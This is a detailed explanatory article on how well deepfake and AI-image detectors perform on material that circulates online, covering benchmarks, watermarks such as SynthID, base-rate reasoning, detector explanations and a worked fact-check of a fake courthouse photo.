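Tactic labels would let a newsroom choose a detector for the fakes it receives, and let developers check whether a component built to find editing traces catches edited videos in particular. Labels that separate harmless cuts from misleading ones would also help. The GroundLie360 paper attributes part of its detector's difficulty in locating the misleading part of a video to the lack of that distinction.

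Such labels take a lot of effort to produce, because someone has to work out how each video misleads. Many videos also combine tactics, such as a false claim supported by old footage, so a useful scheme has to allow several labels for one video.

### Reading a reported score

1. Find out what the team kept out of training. Testing on new pictures from familiar editing tools is the easiest case, and in AUDITS a new technique cost MMFusion far more than a new source did. Check whether the training and test sets share near-copies, and whether the test includes authentic pictures, preferably press photographs.
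2. Find out how the team set the cut-off. A fixed 0.5, or a value chosen on separate validation images, is fair, but a value chosen with the test answers is not. Sometimes one table mixes rules. Wu and colleagues used 0.5 for most networks on LocateEdit-Bench but a cut-off based on equal error rate for ObjectFormer. In *Zero-Shot Detection of AI-Generated Images* (2024), the best cut-off for most detectors moved from one set of photographs to another, so even a fair cut-off may not suit a news desk. If a paper gives only an AUC, look for the share of fakes caught at a low false-positive rate.
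3. Check which compression the team applied, and whether it was the same for authentic and manipulated items. The detector that Miyachi and Uys sell had an AUC of 0.936 on the original images of one benchmark, 0.855 after JPEG compression and 0.799 after shrinking.
4. Look up when the generators or editing tools came out, because a recent paper may test old ones. AUDITS appeared in 2026, but its version of Adobe Firefly dates from 2024, and it includes no instruction-based editors. A high score on it is weak evidence about a picture that someone edited last week by typing a sentence.

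## Testing detectors on material that circulates online

Researchers usually test detectors on files they made or collected, but a news desk often receives a copy of a copy. Suppose someone inpaints a rifle into a photograph 4,000 pixels wide and posts it. The platform shrinks the picture and saves it as a new JPEG. A reader takes a screenshot, crops out the account name, writes "BREAKING" across the top and posts the result. A fact-checker then downloads this version, which is 1,000 pixels wide.

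Shrinking an image can by itself remove much of the noise difference between an inpainted region and the rest of the photo. Going from 4,000 to 1,000 pixels wide averages about 16 old pixels into each new one, which cuts independent noise to a quarter of its strength. If the camera's noise had a strength of 4 brightness levels and the inpainted region's noise a strength of 1, the gap between them shrinks from 3 levels to 0.75, and the next JPEG compression may round that away.

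| Step | What it does to the file | Evidence it weakens |
|---|---|---|
| Resizing | Averages neighbouring pixels | Sensor noise, up-sampling marks, the old JPEG grid |
| Recompression | Rounds off fine detail | Noise, signs of double compression, traces in small regions such as a mouth |
| Cropping | Removes part of the frame and usually shifts the JPEG grid | Comparison with authentic surroundings |
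| Screenshot | Redraws the picture at the screen's size and writes a new file | Camera settings, compression tables, most fine traces |
| Overlaid text | Replaces pixels with flat colour and sharp edges | Everything underneath; it may also cause false alarms |

None of the tests below measures the effect of cropping alone. Some people deliberately process files to evade detectors, and results on ordinary copies may be too optimistic for those files.

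### Deepfake-Eval-2024

Chandra, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, built a test from files that people already had doubts about. They collected files submitted to a free checking site that the non-profit TrueMedia.org opened to journalists and fact-checkers in April 2024 and to the public that September. They added posts on X that the platform's volunteer Community Notes had flagged as possibly manipulated. The collection has 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images, from 88 websites and in 52 languages.

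Seven people labelled the files. They searched for originals, read published fact-checks, compared clips with full recordings and looked for signs of manipulation, such as lips out of sync with the voice. They dropped any file they couldn't decide on. They also removed pictures and videos without a realistic human face, so the test has no faked scenes of missiles or empty flooded streets.

The table gives the AUC of six open-source detectors on their original test data and on the new collection.

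| Detector | Material | Original tests | Deepfake-Eval-2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenConViT | Video | 0.96 | 0.63 |
| FTCN | Video | 0.87 | 0.50 |
| Styleflow | Video | 0.95 | 0.51 |
| Ojha and colleagues | Images | 0.94 | 0.56 |
| DistilDIRE | Images | 0.99 | 0.52 |
| NPR | Images | 0.98 | 0.53 |

Chandra and colleagues report that AUC fell by an average of 50% for video and 45% for images. These are relative falls, so a detector that started at 0.97 and fell by 45% would score about 0.53, barely better than guessing (0.5). The image figure agrees with the table, but the table gives an average fall of about 41% for the three video detectors. The detector of Ojha and colleagues, which had caught fewer than 3% of the fakes in DailyBench, classified nearly everything as fake in this test.

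Commercial tools did better. The team tested the December 2024 versions of products from companies that worked with TrueMedia.org, including Hive, Reality Defender and Sensity AI. Contracts kept the individual results anonymous. The best video tool was 78% accurate, with an AUC of 0.79. The best image tool was 82% accurate, with an AUC of 0.90, and it caught 71% of the fakes with a precision of 0.99. This implies a false-positive rate of about 1%, so most of its errors were missed fakes.

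According to the paper, no tool matched human analysts, whose accuracy it puts at 90% or more, but the team did not test the analysts. It inferred that figure from a check in which the team leader reviewed a tenth of the labels and disagreed with 6.6% of the video labels and 9% of the image labels. The analysts could also search the web, while most of the detectors had only the file. The result supports having a person investigate, but it doesn't show that people can spot fakes by eye.

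### A simple baseline that nearly caught up

Chandra and colleagues also retrained the open-source detectors on 60% of the collection and tested them on the rest. The best image detector reached 69% accuracy. Ojha and colleagues' detector, a single trained layer on a frozen encoder, got 63% by labeling every image fake.

Castaneda, So-Tang and Gurung (2025), in *Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection*, thought that the simple approach had been badly tuned. They used the same split of 1,161 training images and 789 test images. They also added one classifying layer to a pretrained network, but trained the whole network because freezing the pretrained part gave worse results. Their best version was 81% accurate, compared with 82% for the best commercial tool and 61% for always answering "fake".

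Much of the gain came from the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. One network scored from 61% to 85% on the 116 images the team set aside for tuning, depending on the starting rate and how the rate changed during training. The exact figures are imprecise because there were so few images, but a poor published score can evidently reflect careless tuning.

Castaneda's network had trained on pictures from the same sources and the same year as the test, while the vendors had not seen the collection, so the 81% doesn't show that free detectors match commercial ones in general. The result is consistent with Chandra and colleagues' suspicion that the vendors' advantage comes mostly from their training data.

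A more recent product, the April 2026 version of BitMind's detector, was not measurably better on these images. Miyachi and Uys, who work at BitMind, report an AUC of 0.915, with a margin of error that includes the 0.90 of the best tool from 2024. With the cut-off set to flag 1% of authentic images, the detector caught 58% of the fakes.

### Political deepfakes

Lin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Fit for Purpose?*, tested detectors on 232 political images and 173 political videos from social media. These came from their Political Deepfakes Incident Database, which covers mostly American incidents since 2018 and includes genuine pictures that somebody had wrongly called fake. Twelve of the detectors came from universities and three from a programme of DARPA, the US military's research agency.

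| Group | Best AUC, images | Best AUC, video |
|---|---|---|
| Academic detectors | 0.748 | 0.737 |
| Government-funded detectors | 0.572 | 0.660 |
| Commercial tools | 0.962 | 0.780 |
| Paid vision-language models | 0.966 | 0.853 |
| Free vision-language models | 0.744 | 0.518 |

One of the government-funded detectors classified more than 99% of the fake images as real. Lin and colleagues note that these detectors were trained on a narrow set of generators and that the programme ended some time ago, so they may no longer be receiving updates. The academic detectors were all trained on a recent dataset with many generators. The comparison therefore reflects the age and range of the training data more than the source of funding.

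Accuracy is a poor measure on this collection because about 86% of the images and 82% of the videos are fake. F3Net had the highest image accuracy of the academic detectors, at 89.4%. The published percentages for these detectors are consistent with a subset of 173 fake and 15 authentic images. F3Net caught 168 of the fakes, which alone accounts for its accuracy (168 of 188), so it must have labeled all 15 authentic images fake. With so few authentic images, the AUCs in the table are also imprecise.

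Of the nine commercial image tools, Reality Defender was 93.5% accurate and four were less than 65% accurate, although several companies advertise 98% or 99% accuracy. On video, all three commercial tools were less accurate than simply labeling every video fake. Hive had the highest AUC of the three, 0.78, but at the usual threshold it classified 66% of the fake videos as real.

GPT-5 had the highest AUC on both images and video. Lin and colleagues suggest that paid models benefit from looking things up online. Many of the incidents were at least a year old and had published fact-checks, so the score may partly measure whether somebody had already debunked the item.

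### VendorBench-100 and tools that decline to answer

Deshmukh, Rashidunnabi and colleagues ran 36 tools on the same 100 images for *VendorBench-100* (July 2026). Five were commercial services, seven were vision-language models and 24 were open-source detectors. The team hand-picked the 79 fakes and 21 authentic photographs to be difficult. Some of the fakes are real scenes with a small AI edit, and 78 of the 100 files are no more than 256 pixels on their longer side.

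Because most of the images are fake, the team ranked tools by the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC):

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

TP and TN are the numbers of fake and authentic items classified correctly, FP is the number of authentic items labeled fake, and FN is the number of fakes missed. A perfect detector has a Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) of 1, and one that guesses at random scores about 0. Reality Defender correctly identified 66 of the 79 fakes and 19 of the 21 authentic photographs, so its MCC is (66 × 19 − 2 × 13) / √(68 × 79 × 21 × 32), or 0.65.

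| Tool | Fakes caught | Photographs passed | Accuracy | AUC | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Defend | 99% | 86% | 96% | 0.98 | 0.88 |
| Reality Defender | 84% | 90% | 85% | 0.89 | 0.65 |
| Gemini | 52% | 95% | 61% | 0.70 | 0.39 |
| TruthScan | 35% | 100% | 49% | 0.92 | 0.32 |
| DRCT, open source | 35% | 90% | 47% | 0.87 | 0.23 |
| GLM-5.2 | 90% | 0% | 71% | 0.47 | −0.15 |

TruthScan generally gave fakes higher scores than real images, but it caught only about a third of the fakes because most scored below the 0.5 cut-off. GLM-5.2 classified every photograph as fake but had higher accuracy than Gemini. Each photograph accounts for nearly five points in the third column, so small differences there are not meaningful.

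When a tool refused an image or the request failed, Deshmukh and colleagues left that image out of all the tool's scores and reported the share it had answered as "coverage". Only Neural Defend (99%) and the vision-language model Nemotron (94%) fell short of full coverage, so the rule hardly matters here, but it could matter a lot for tools that answer less often. A tool that answers 50 images out of 100 and gets 45 right is 90% accurate by this rule, but a newsroom using it would have correct answers for only 45 of its 100 images.

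Chandra and colleagues also left out files that a detector couldn't process. In the political test, the tool Incode rejected pictures in which it found no face or only a very small one, so its 91% accuracy covers only the pictures it accepted.

Chameleon, another collection chosen for difficulty, consists of generated images from online communities that people mistook for photographs. Miyachi and Uys report that the best published method was about 65% accurate on it.

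### Subtitles, lighting and head position

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Deepfake Detection Fail in the Real World?*, tried to find out which features of online video cause detectors to fail. Their dataset, DeepFake-MIX, has more than 50,000 clips and covers 26 forgery techniques. About 5,000 of the clips come from platforms such as TikTok, YouTube and Bilibili. The accuracy of the detector LAA-Net fell from 99% to 69% on the platform clips.

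The team then added typical overlays to existing test videos, so the faces and forgeries stayed the same. Danmu, viewers' comments that scroll across the picture, are common on Chinese video sites. The table gives NPR's accuracy, in percent, after training on three older datasets.

| Training data | No overlay | Watermark | Subtitles | Danmu | Stickers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceForensics++ | 84.9 | 56.1 | 58.9 | 44.6 | 54.3 |
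| Celeb-DF | 90.6 | 60.7 | 46.9 | 51.2 | 57.1 |
| DeeperForensics | 99.0 | 66.2 | 74.8 | 80.5 | 67.2 |

Every overlay lowered performance by at least 18 points, and the most harmful one depended on the training data. Chandra and colleagues found a smaller effect in still images, where retrained detectors were 9% less accurate on pictures with text on them.

Retouching increased both kinds of error. Heavy brightening of faces raised the share of fakes that ResNet-50 classified as real from 22% to 35%. Heavy skin smoothing raised the share of authentic faces it classified as fake from 27% to 39%, which is a problem for ordinary users of beauty filters.

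The lighting tests used face swaps made from studio recordings of actors. Across nine lighting set-ups, LAA-Net's accuracy ranged from 60% to 78% and Freq-Net's from 67% to 79%. Light from one side tended to make forgeries easier to detect, and strong light from above or below made them harder to detect. NPR seems much more sensitive to lighting, with accuracy from 57% to 91%, but in seven of the nine set-ups its accuracy and F1 are consistent with a detector that gives every clip the same verdict. Its variation may therefore come from the mix of real and fake clips rather than the lighting.

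Head position mattered less, with LAA-Net scoring between 62% and 72% across seven positions. The evaluation did not test how fast or how much the head moved.

### The same file before and after processing

Social-media clips differ from laboratory clips in the people shown, the forgeries and the compression. In *Bridging the Gap*, Montibeller, Shullani and colleagues (2025) varied only the compression, using FaceForensics++ videos before and after upload to Facebook and YouTube. They trained four networks on files that had never been on a platform. When tested on the Facebook copies, these networks recognised authentic videos about as well as networks trained differently, but caught far fewer fakes. Two of the researchers work at the company Truebees.

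Detectors lose much less accuracy on shared and recaptured images when their training includes such images. Di Chiara and colleagues trained detectors on a mix of original images, images shared repeatedly on social media, and images photographed or captured again from a screen. After this training, CNNSpot was 95.7% accurate on originals, 95.0% on shared images and 95.6% on recaptured ones. Qwen2.5-VL, a vision-language model without this training, was 71% accurate on originals, 60% on shared images and 56% on recaptured ones.

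In *Evaluating Deepfake Detectors in the Wild* (2025), Pirogov and Artemev, who work at the identity-verification company Sumsub, tested how individual processing steps affect detectors, using more than 500,000 face-swapped images. Shiohara and Yamasaki's detector, trained on self-blended images, had an AUC of 0.955 on swaps made with SimSwap. JPEG compression at quality 75 lowered this to 0.855, and shrinking the images to 128 pixels lowered it to 0.386.

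An AUC below 0.5 means that the detector tended to score the shrunken fakes as more authentic than the real photographs. The team processed only the fakes, though, whereas a platform processes everything. That difference can also raise a detector's score, as it probably did for MAT, another of the six they tested. MAT improved from 0.80 to 0.88 after compression, which only the fakes had undergone. The Sumsub test shows that these detectors are sensitive to processing, but it doesn't measure how well they would work on a social network.

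### Three causes of failure

Detectors fail on circulating material because the generator is new, a platform has processed the file, or the subject or style is unfamiliar. Deepfake-Eval-2024 and the political test combine all three causes, so they measure how badly detectors fail but can't show which cause is responsible. Narrower experiments come closer to separating the causes.

| Cause | Experiment | What stayed the same | Result |
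|---|---|---|---|
| New generator or editing tool | AUDITS, which withholds some editing techniques from training | Source of the photographs | MMFusion's AUC on news pictures fell from 0.97 to 0.74 |
| Platform processing | Montibeller and colleagues' videos before and after upload | People, forgeries and detector | Detectors caught far fewer fakes |
| Unfamiliar content | Di Chiara and colleagues' authentic photographs from two collections | Detector and platform | 82% of one collection passed as real, 10% of the other |

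The last row concerns LITE, a system that predicts whether an image is original, shared or recaptured and passes it to a vision-language model trained for that kind. On images shared through Facebook, LITE detected at least 95% of the fakes from every generator. It correctly classified 82% of the real photographs in FORLAB, but only 10% of those in FFHQ, which contains aligned and cropped portraits. Di Chiara and colleagues think this is because the polished portraits look like the output of modern generators. The other detectors were less affected, so the cause is partly LITE itself.

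Detectors' errors on Deepfake-Eval-2024 also suggest that different causes of error need different fixes. Before retraining, two video detectors were 21% less accurate on clips that looked as if a diffusion model had made them, and retraining on the collection narrowed this gap to 5%. For videos altered somewhere other than the face, the gap grew from 17% to 35%. More examples can teach a detector to recognize a new generator's output, but a detector designed to look at faces will still miss an altered background.

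### Imitating platforms or retraining continuously

Montibeller and colleagues offer a cheap remedy for platform processing. Platforms limit how many videos a researcher can upload, so the team imitates their compression on its own computers:

1. Upload a small set of videos and download the platform's copies.
2. Compress each original to the size of the platform's copy, more and more strongly, until its data rate is no higher than the copy's. Record the setting.
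3. Average the settings for each picture size, and apply them to as many other videos as needed.

The estimates became stable with about 30 videos per resolution. Montibeller and colleagues then trained detectors further on either real uploads or imitations of them. Both kinds of training restored performance about equally well, and the detectors caught far more fakes among shared copies than those without this training. The gains appear only in charts, without exact figures. Training on imitations worked less well for YouTube copies of fakes made with NeuralTextures, an expression-editing method. A 2025 repeat with new uploads, including to BlueSky, gave broadly similar results, though they were less consistent where upload limits left fewer videos for the estimates.

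Continuous retraining, as in BitMind's competition, is another way to deal with new generators. The video detector's AUC on recent generators rose from 0.864 in the November 2025 version to 0.936 in the April 2026 version, a slightly larger gain than the image detector's. Miyachi and Uys note that the detectors' design may also have changed between versions, so fresh data may account for only part of either gain.

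A stricter test used fakes that the competition produced more than two months after the April version was finished. That version caught 92% of the images and 80% of the videos. The test included no authentic files, so it did not measure false alarms. The fakes also came from the same competition that supplies the training data.

The two remedies address different problems, and their gains can't be ranked because one team tested old face swaps on new platforms and the other tested new generators. A newsroom would want a detector that uses both. The remedy for unfamiliar content is the weakest so far. When Yang and colleagues added random watermarks, subtitles, comments and stickers to the training videos, accuracy on platform material rose by about 5%, only a small part of the accuracy lost to such overlays in their tests.

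## Using a detector's result in a news check

On 1 December 2026 an account on X posted a picture of Andrew and Tristan Tate, two internet personalities in custody in Miami, leaving a federal courthouse in beige jumpsuits and handcuffs. The fact-check that followed the same day, Lead Stories' *FAKE Image Shows Andrew and Tristan Tate Leaving U.S. District Court* (2026), used two automated tools, a court order and a photo agency's archive. A news desk can check such a picture in this order:

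1. Find the earliest copy.
2. Look for a signed record of the file's history, or a watermark.
3. Run a detector suited to the suspected manipulation.
4. Compare the picture with evidence that doesn't come from the file.
5. Decide what to publish.

A news desk does the quickest checks first, such as looking for a dated earlier copy or a watermark. Either can settle the matter in minutes, and even when neither does, the desk learns what kind of manipulation to suspect.

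### The earliest copy

The X post appeared a day after the hearing it claimed to illustrate, so its date was consistent with the claim. A copy from before 30 November would have disproved it. The earliest copy is also usually the least compressed, so it is the best one to give a detector.

A journalist should open the search results and read the dates, because the AI summaries that now appear above them can repeat the false caption. Full Fact's *Google Lens's AI overviews shared misleading information about images* gives several examples involving real footage that the British fact-checking charity had already identified as miscaptioned. Google replied that search results back up the overviews and that the overviews rarely contain invented information. An overview can still be wrong when it matches the search results, because most pages that carry a video may also carry the false caption.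 Several chatbots also gave misinformation about fake images when Full Fact (2026) asked about them, even after the charity had published its own checks.

### Signed records and watermarks

Content Credentials, a standard backed by camera makers and software companies, attach a signed history to a file. The camera or editing program computes a hash, a short number that changes if the file changes, and signs it with a secret key. Anyone can verify the signature with the matching public key. Valid credentials show which device or program produced the file and what edits it recorded. A screenshot is a new file without them. Deshmukh and colleagues point out that the scheme depends on voluntary adoption, so most pictures have no credentials.

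A watermark is a pattern hidden in an image's pixels. In a simple version, a generator raises some pixels by one brightness level and lowers others by one, following a secret pattern. A checker who has the pattern takes the noise at each pixel, reverses its sign wherever the pattern lowered the pixel, and averages the results. Over 400 pixels, if the noise has a standard deviation of 4 levels, the average for an unmarked photograph typically differs from 0 by about 4/√400, or 0.2. The average for a marked picture is close to 1, five times that typical difference. About one unmarked photograph in 3.5 million would have an average that high by chance.

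A learned detector judges an image by its resemblance to training examples rather than by testing for a deliberate mark, so its false-positive rate depends on which authentic pictures it is given. Google's SynthID does add a deliberate mark, but neural networks write and read that mark, so its error rate has to be measured by testing.

Google opened its SynthID Detector website to everyone on 7 October 2026. Constantin (2026), in *Google opens SynthID Detector to all to spot AI images, video, audio*, reports that the site covers media from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao, and that a positive result doesn't show whether a file was made with AI or edited with it. The site found a mark from Google's tools in the Tate picture. A mark can survive screenshots. According to The Next Web's *Google’s SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake*, the fact-checking site Snopes found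 one in a fake hospital picture of the US senator Mitch McConnell after it had passed through screenshots on several platforms.

The absence of a mark shows much less:

- The picture may come from a company that uses a different watermark or none.
- Someone may have removed the mark. EBU Spotlight, a verification site of the European Broadcasting Union, notes that internet users have built tools that claim to do this.
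- Ordinary editing may have damaged it. Constantin cites a Reuters test from July in which Meta's checker missed Meta's own fakes after cropping.
- The person checking may have used the wrong tool. In Google's chatbot Gemini, the check recognised only Google's marks, according to Google's *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio*.

A chatbot can also misreport a detector's result. Schenk (2026), in *Google Gemini SynthID AI Watermark Detector Appears To Mix Up Results*, tested Gemini for Lead Stories with files of known origin. He uploaded a real file and then a generated one to the same chat, or the reverse, and asked about each. Gemini repeated its first answer for the second file every time. Google fixed the fault in July 2026. Gemini's replies can still mix the watermark check with the model's own judgment, since Google's *How we’re bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app*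 describes Gemini as also using "its own reasoning". Results from a website that reports only the watermark are easier to interpret.

### When the watermark check itself is in doubt

On 21 October 2026, two weeks after the public launch, Full Fact (2026) published an investigation of the SynthID Detector. The tool had labelled five images shared by politicians as "made or edited" with AI, but the people who posted them denied this. Google updated the detector after the investigation.

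The five cases have more than one possible explanation. The detector may have found a mark where there was none. An aide or a phone app may have retouched a picture with a Google tool without the politician knowing, in which case the label was correct and the denial was honest. A politician may also have had reasons to deny that a picture was edited. Full Fact calls the images "apparently real", and a denial alone can't support a much stronger claim. But Google's decision to change the detector suggests that at least some of the labels were wrong.

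In February 2026 the photographer Georg Berg had already reported a similar fault to Google's vulnerability programme. Berg (2026) describes how SynthID flagged authentic photographs as Google AI when they had been developed from raw camera files with the masking tools in Adobe Lightroom. Masking lets a photographer adjust one part of a picture, so on his account carefully edited press photographs would be wrongly flagged more often than snapshots. This is one person's report, and it doesn't measure how often the fault occurs.

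A watermark is still much stronger evidence than a learned detector's score. But a news desk that relied on a SynthID result from before the update has reason to check the file again. A desk that gets a surprising positive result should ask the photographer for the original camera file.

### What a flag is worth

Lead Stories also ran the Tate picture through a detector from the company Hive, which rated it 99.9% likely to be AI-generated. This type of detector was suitable because the whole picture appeared to be generated. A guide from the Global Investigative Journalism Network (GIJN) warns that a detector for generated images may miss a face swap.

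The chance that a flagged image is manipulated depends on the share of manipulated images among all those checked. Suppose a news desk runs a detector on the 1,000 images it receives in a week, 20 of which are manipulated. If the detector flags 90% of the manipulated images (18) and 5% of the 980 authentic ones (49), only 18 of the 67 flagged images, or 27%, are manipulated.

Now suppose the desk runs the detector only on images already under suspicion, and half of those are manipulated. The same detector flags 450 manipulated images and 25 authentic ones, so a flag is right 95% of the time. According to Full Fact's *What's the harm?* (2026), AI-generated false content makes up nearly a quarter of what the charity checks, so the middle row of the table uses a share of 24%. That figure includes claims with no picture, so the row is only a rough guide.

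| Manipulated images in 1,000 | Caught | Authentic images flagged | Chance that a flag is right | Chance that an unflagged image is manipulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18 | 49 | 27% | 0.2% |
| 240 | 216 | 38 | 85% | 3% |
| 500 | 450 | 25 | 95% | 10% |

The chance that an image is manipulated, whether or not the detector flags it, rises with the share of manipulated images among those checked. In a set of suspicious images, a flagged image is almost certainly fake, but one in ten unflagged images is also fake.

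The calculation is shorter in odds. The detector flags 90% of manipulated images and 5% of authentic ones, so a flag multiplies the odds of manipulation by 0.90/0.05 = 18. Odds of 20 to 980 become 360 to 980, which is a probability of 27%, as before. Most detectors did worse than this on material that had circulated online, so a flag from them raises the odds by less.

The reason for suspecting an image also matters. A picture that merely looks odd to someone is only slightly more likely to be fake than any other. In *XPlainVerse* (2026), a benchmark of explanations for manipulated images, people judged 46% of the fakes to be manipulated, but also 33% of the real pictures. Their suspicion therefore multiplies the odds that a picture is fake by about 1.4, which would raise a 2% chance to under 3%. The developers had kept only convincing fakes, so people would do better on clumsy ones. A source's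 refusal to say where a picture came from, or a detail that contradicts the known facts, is much stronger evidence.

### Scores, cut-offs and no verdict

A detector is calibrated if about 90 of every 100 images it scores at 0.9 are manipulated, and its other scores are similarly accurate. Calibration holds only for a particular mix of images. If a detector was calibrated on equal numbers of real and manipulated images, a score of 0.9 means the odds that an image from that mix is manipulated are 9 to 1. Where only 2% of images are manipulated, the same score means odds of 9 to 49, or a probability of about 16%. A score of 0.999 would mean a probability of about 95% there, instead of 99.9%.

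Few journalists can tell whether a commercial detector's score is calibrated, or on what data, and the default cut-off can be badly placed, as TruthScan's was. Some services return a score for each category, while others return a tag or a sentence, so averaging results from several tools has no clear meaning.

A newsroom can set its own cut-off by running the detector on archive photographs taken by its own staff, resized and compressed as they would be on a social network, and raising the cut-off until the detector flags few enough of them. This needs a fair number of photographs, because a detector that wrongly flags 3% of authentic images still has about a 5% chance of flagging none in a sample of 100.

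Nobody has to turn every score into a verdict. Suppose a desk has 200 suspicious pictures, half of them manipulated. With one cut-off at 0.5, the detector flags 85 of the manipulated pictures and 15 of the authentic ones, so it makes 30 errors. The desk might instead accept only scores above 0.95 or below 0.2:

| Score | Manipulated | Authentic | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.95 | 60 | 2 | Manipulated |
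| 0.2 to 0.95 | 35 | 33 | None |
| Below 0.2 | 5 | 65 | Authentic |

This scheme now gives 7 errors in 132 verdicts and leaves 68 pictures for a person to investigate. The low scores are the dangerous part, because detectors often give low scores to images from a generator they weren't trained on. The five fakes in the bottom row could easily become fifty when a popular new generator appears. A cautious desk would accept only the high scores and also treat low ones as no verdict.

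### Why a second detector may add little

Lead Stories ran two tools on the Tate picture. A second tool strengthens the first one's result only if the two don't make the same mistakes.

Suppose a second detector, which also catches 90% of fakes and wrongly flags 5% of authentic images, checks the 67 flagged images. If its errors are independent of the first detector's, it will confirm about 16 of the 18 fakes and only 2 or 3 of the 49 false alarms, so 87% of the images that both flag are manipulated. If it makes exactly the same errors, it confirms all 67, and the share stays at 27%. If the errors partly overlap, it might confirm 17 of the fakes and half of the false alarms, and the share would be about 41%.

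Detectors that share training data tend towards the bad end of this range. Two detectors trained on GenImage could both learn to treat JPEG compression as a sign of authenticity, and might then both pass a recompressed fake and flag an uncompressed photograph. A shared pretrained encoder, such as CLIP or DINOv3, can have a similar effect. Journalists usually can't check for this because, as GIJN points out, the makers of most online tools publish too little about how they developed them.

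Hive's detector and SynthID make a better pair. Hive's detector responds to an image's resemblance to AI-generated ones, while SynthID detects a watermark that Google put in the file. If one is wrong about a photograph, there is little reason to expect the other to be wrong too.

### Heat maps and written explanations

Some tools add a coloured map to the score. The map can be a mask from a localisation network or a heat map, computed after the verdict, that estimates which parts of the picture influenced the score. The two look alike on a screen, but a red patch on a heat map doesn't mean that anyone altered that patch. The detector might have responded to a face because it learned mostly from faces. *INSIGHT* (2025) criticises such heat maps for being coarse and giving no reason for marking an area.

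Detectors built on vision-language models can explain their results in words. SIDA (2025) sorts pictures into real, fully generated and tampered, outlines the tampered region and describes what is wrong. According to *When Eyes Betray AI* (2026), it builds on a model with 13 billion weights that can outline objects named in text. FakeShield is a similar system. The table shows the share of pictures in each class that four models classified correctly in the test set of SID-Set, SIDA's own dataset, as reported in *EviDet* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026).

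| Model | Writes explanations? | Real | Fully generated | Tampered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B, without special training | Yes | 97.4% | 37.0% | 4.0% |
| SIDA-13B | Yes | 89.6% | 98.5% | 92.9% |
| MaskCLIP | No | 95.4% | 98.1% | 97.5% |
| EviDet | Yes, after the verdict | 98.8% | 100.0% | 99.5% |

Qwen3-VL misclassified nearly every tampered picture, so asking a general chatbot of that size is a risky way to check one. SIDA wrongly classed a tenth of the real pictures as generated or tampered. In the pile with 20 manipulated images, that would mean about 100 false alarms, and SIDA would write a paragraph for each explaining what was supposedly wrong with the photograph.

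Researchers disagree about whether learning to explain improves detection. *When Eyes Betray AI* cites an earlier experiment in which a model trained to write explanations scored 2.7 points higher than the same model trained only to classify. Giakoumoglou and colleagues consider explaining models weaker detectors, so their system FOX reaches its verdict before a language model writes anything. *Metric-Aligned Group Relative Policy Optimization for Explainable Deepfake Detection* (2026) also favours deciding first, because a model trained that way needs less data. Deciding first keeps the explanation from weakening the verdict, but the explanation then can't have been the reason for it.

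EviDet tries to connect the two. Its detector scores each patch of the picture for how strongly it supports a verdict of "fake". During training, a program hides either the high-scoring patches or the rest. The verdict must survive on the high-scoring patches alone and weaken without them. A language model then writes the explanation, and at each word the program compares the word's probability with and without the patch scores:

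score = ln *p*(with) + α × [ln *p*(with) − ln *p*(without)]

With α set to 1, the word "lighting", which has a probability of 0.25 with or without the patch scores, scores −1.39. The word "edge", with a probability of 0.20 with the patch scores and 0.10 without, scores −0.92 and is chosen. This scoring discourages stock phrases such as "inconsistent lighting" that would suit any picture. The link between the patch scores and the final verdict is still loose, because a patch that scores 0 keeps half the weight of one that scores 1.

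### Are the explanations right, and do they help?

A language model hallucinates here when it describes a flaw that isn't in the picture. On TriDF, a benchmark in which people annotated the visible flaws of fakes, EviDet's method cut the rate of hallucinated claims from 0.73 to 0.54, so about half of the claims were still wrong. Jiang-Lin, Huang and colleagues (2025) found in *TriDF* that hallucination can also badly disrupt a model's verdict.

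Other evaluations are easier to pass. *Rethinking VLMs for Image Forgery Detection and Localization* (2026) presents a successor to SIDA and asks people, and separately GPT-5, whether the successor's mask and explanation or SIDA's are closer to a reference answer. The successor clearly won, which shows that it writes more like the reference, but not that its text gives the real basis of its verdict. In *Specialist-Generalist Fusion with Outcome-Supervised Rationales for Deepfake Detection* (2026), three computer-vision experts rated a detector's explanations about as highly as human ones. Every picture was a fake that the detector had classified correctly, so the experts never saw it explain a mistake.

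The evidence on people who would use such tools is about their preferences and confidence. *LayLens* (2025) describes a survey in which 15 people each examined ten manipulated images. They preferred simplified explanations to technical ones 65% of the time and found them clearer, though not significantly more accurate. Afterwards, 80% felt more confident about spotting deepfakes. All ten images were fakes, so the survey couldn't show whether anyone had become better at telling fakes from photographs. People who had only grown more suspicious would have given the same answers. Among ordinary users in *XPlainVerse*, 47% found the simple explanation more useful and 38% the complex one.

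A proper test of a detector's written explanations would show people real and fake pictures, including some the detector got wrong, and compare their verdicts with and without the explanations. Zhang, Chen and colleagues argue that a convincing explanation makes a wrong verdict harder to catch. Until someone shows otherwise, a journalist should treat the explanation as a list of places to look, for example by counting the fingers if it mentions a hand with six.

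### Evidence from outside the file

In the Tate check, Lead Stories used the two tools and also cited a court order that bans photography inside the courthouse, including the lobby. The order is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the picture supposedly shows the brothers leaving, and someone outside could have taken it. The stronger evidence is a Reuters gallery with 11 photographs of the brothers' lawyers outside the building, before and after the hearing, and none of the brothers. Agency photographers were there, and a photo of the two men in handcuffs would have sold best.

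Comparing a picture with other images of the same event can also provide most of the evidence that it is fake. A picture of heavy damage to a tower in Saudi Arabia didn't match official images of the attacks, and OpenAI's checking tool identified it as made with OpenAI's tools, according to Full Fact's *AI picture of Saudi tower attack circulates online* (2026).

Such evidence is getting harder to find. In *When seeing is no longer believing*, Abu-Fadel (2026) summarises interviews in which investigators describe far less footage from Iran and Gaza than from earlier wars, and notes that the satellite company Planet Labs stopped releasing daily images of the Middle East in April. Independence matters as much for this evidence as it does for detectors. After the explosion at Al-Ahli hospital in Gaza in 2023, news organisations that examined the same bystander footage reached conflicting conclusions,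 and the Associated Press amended its analysis when new videos appeared.

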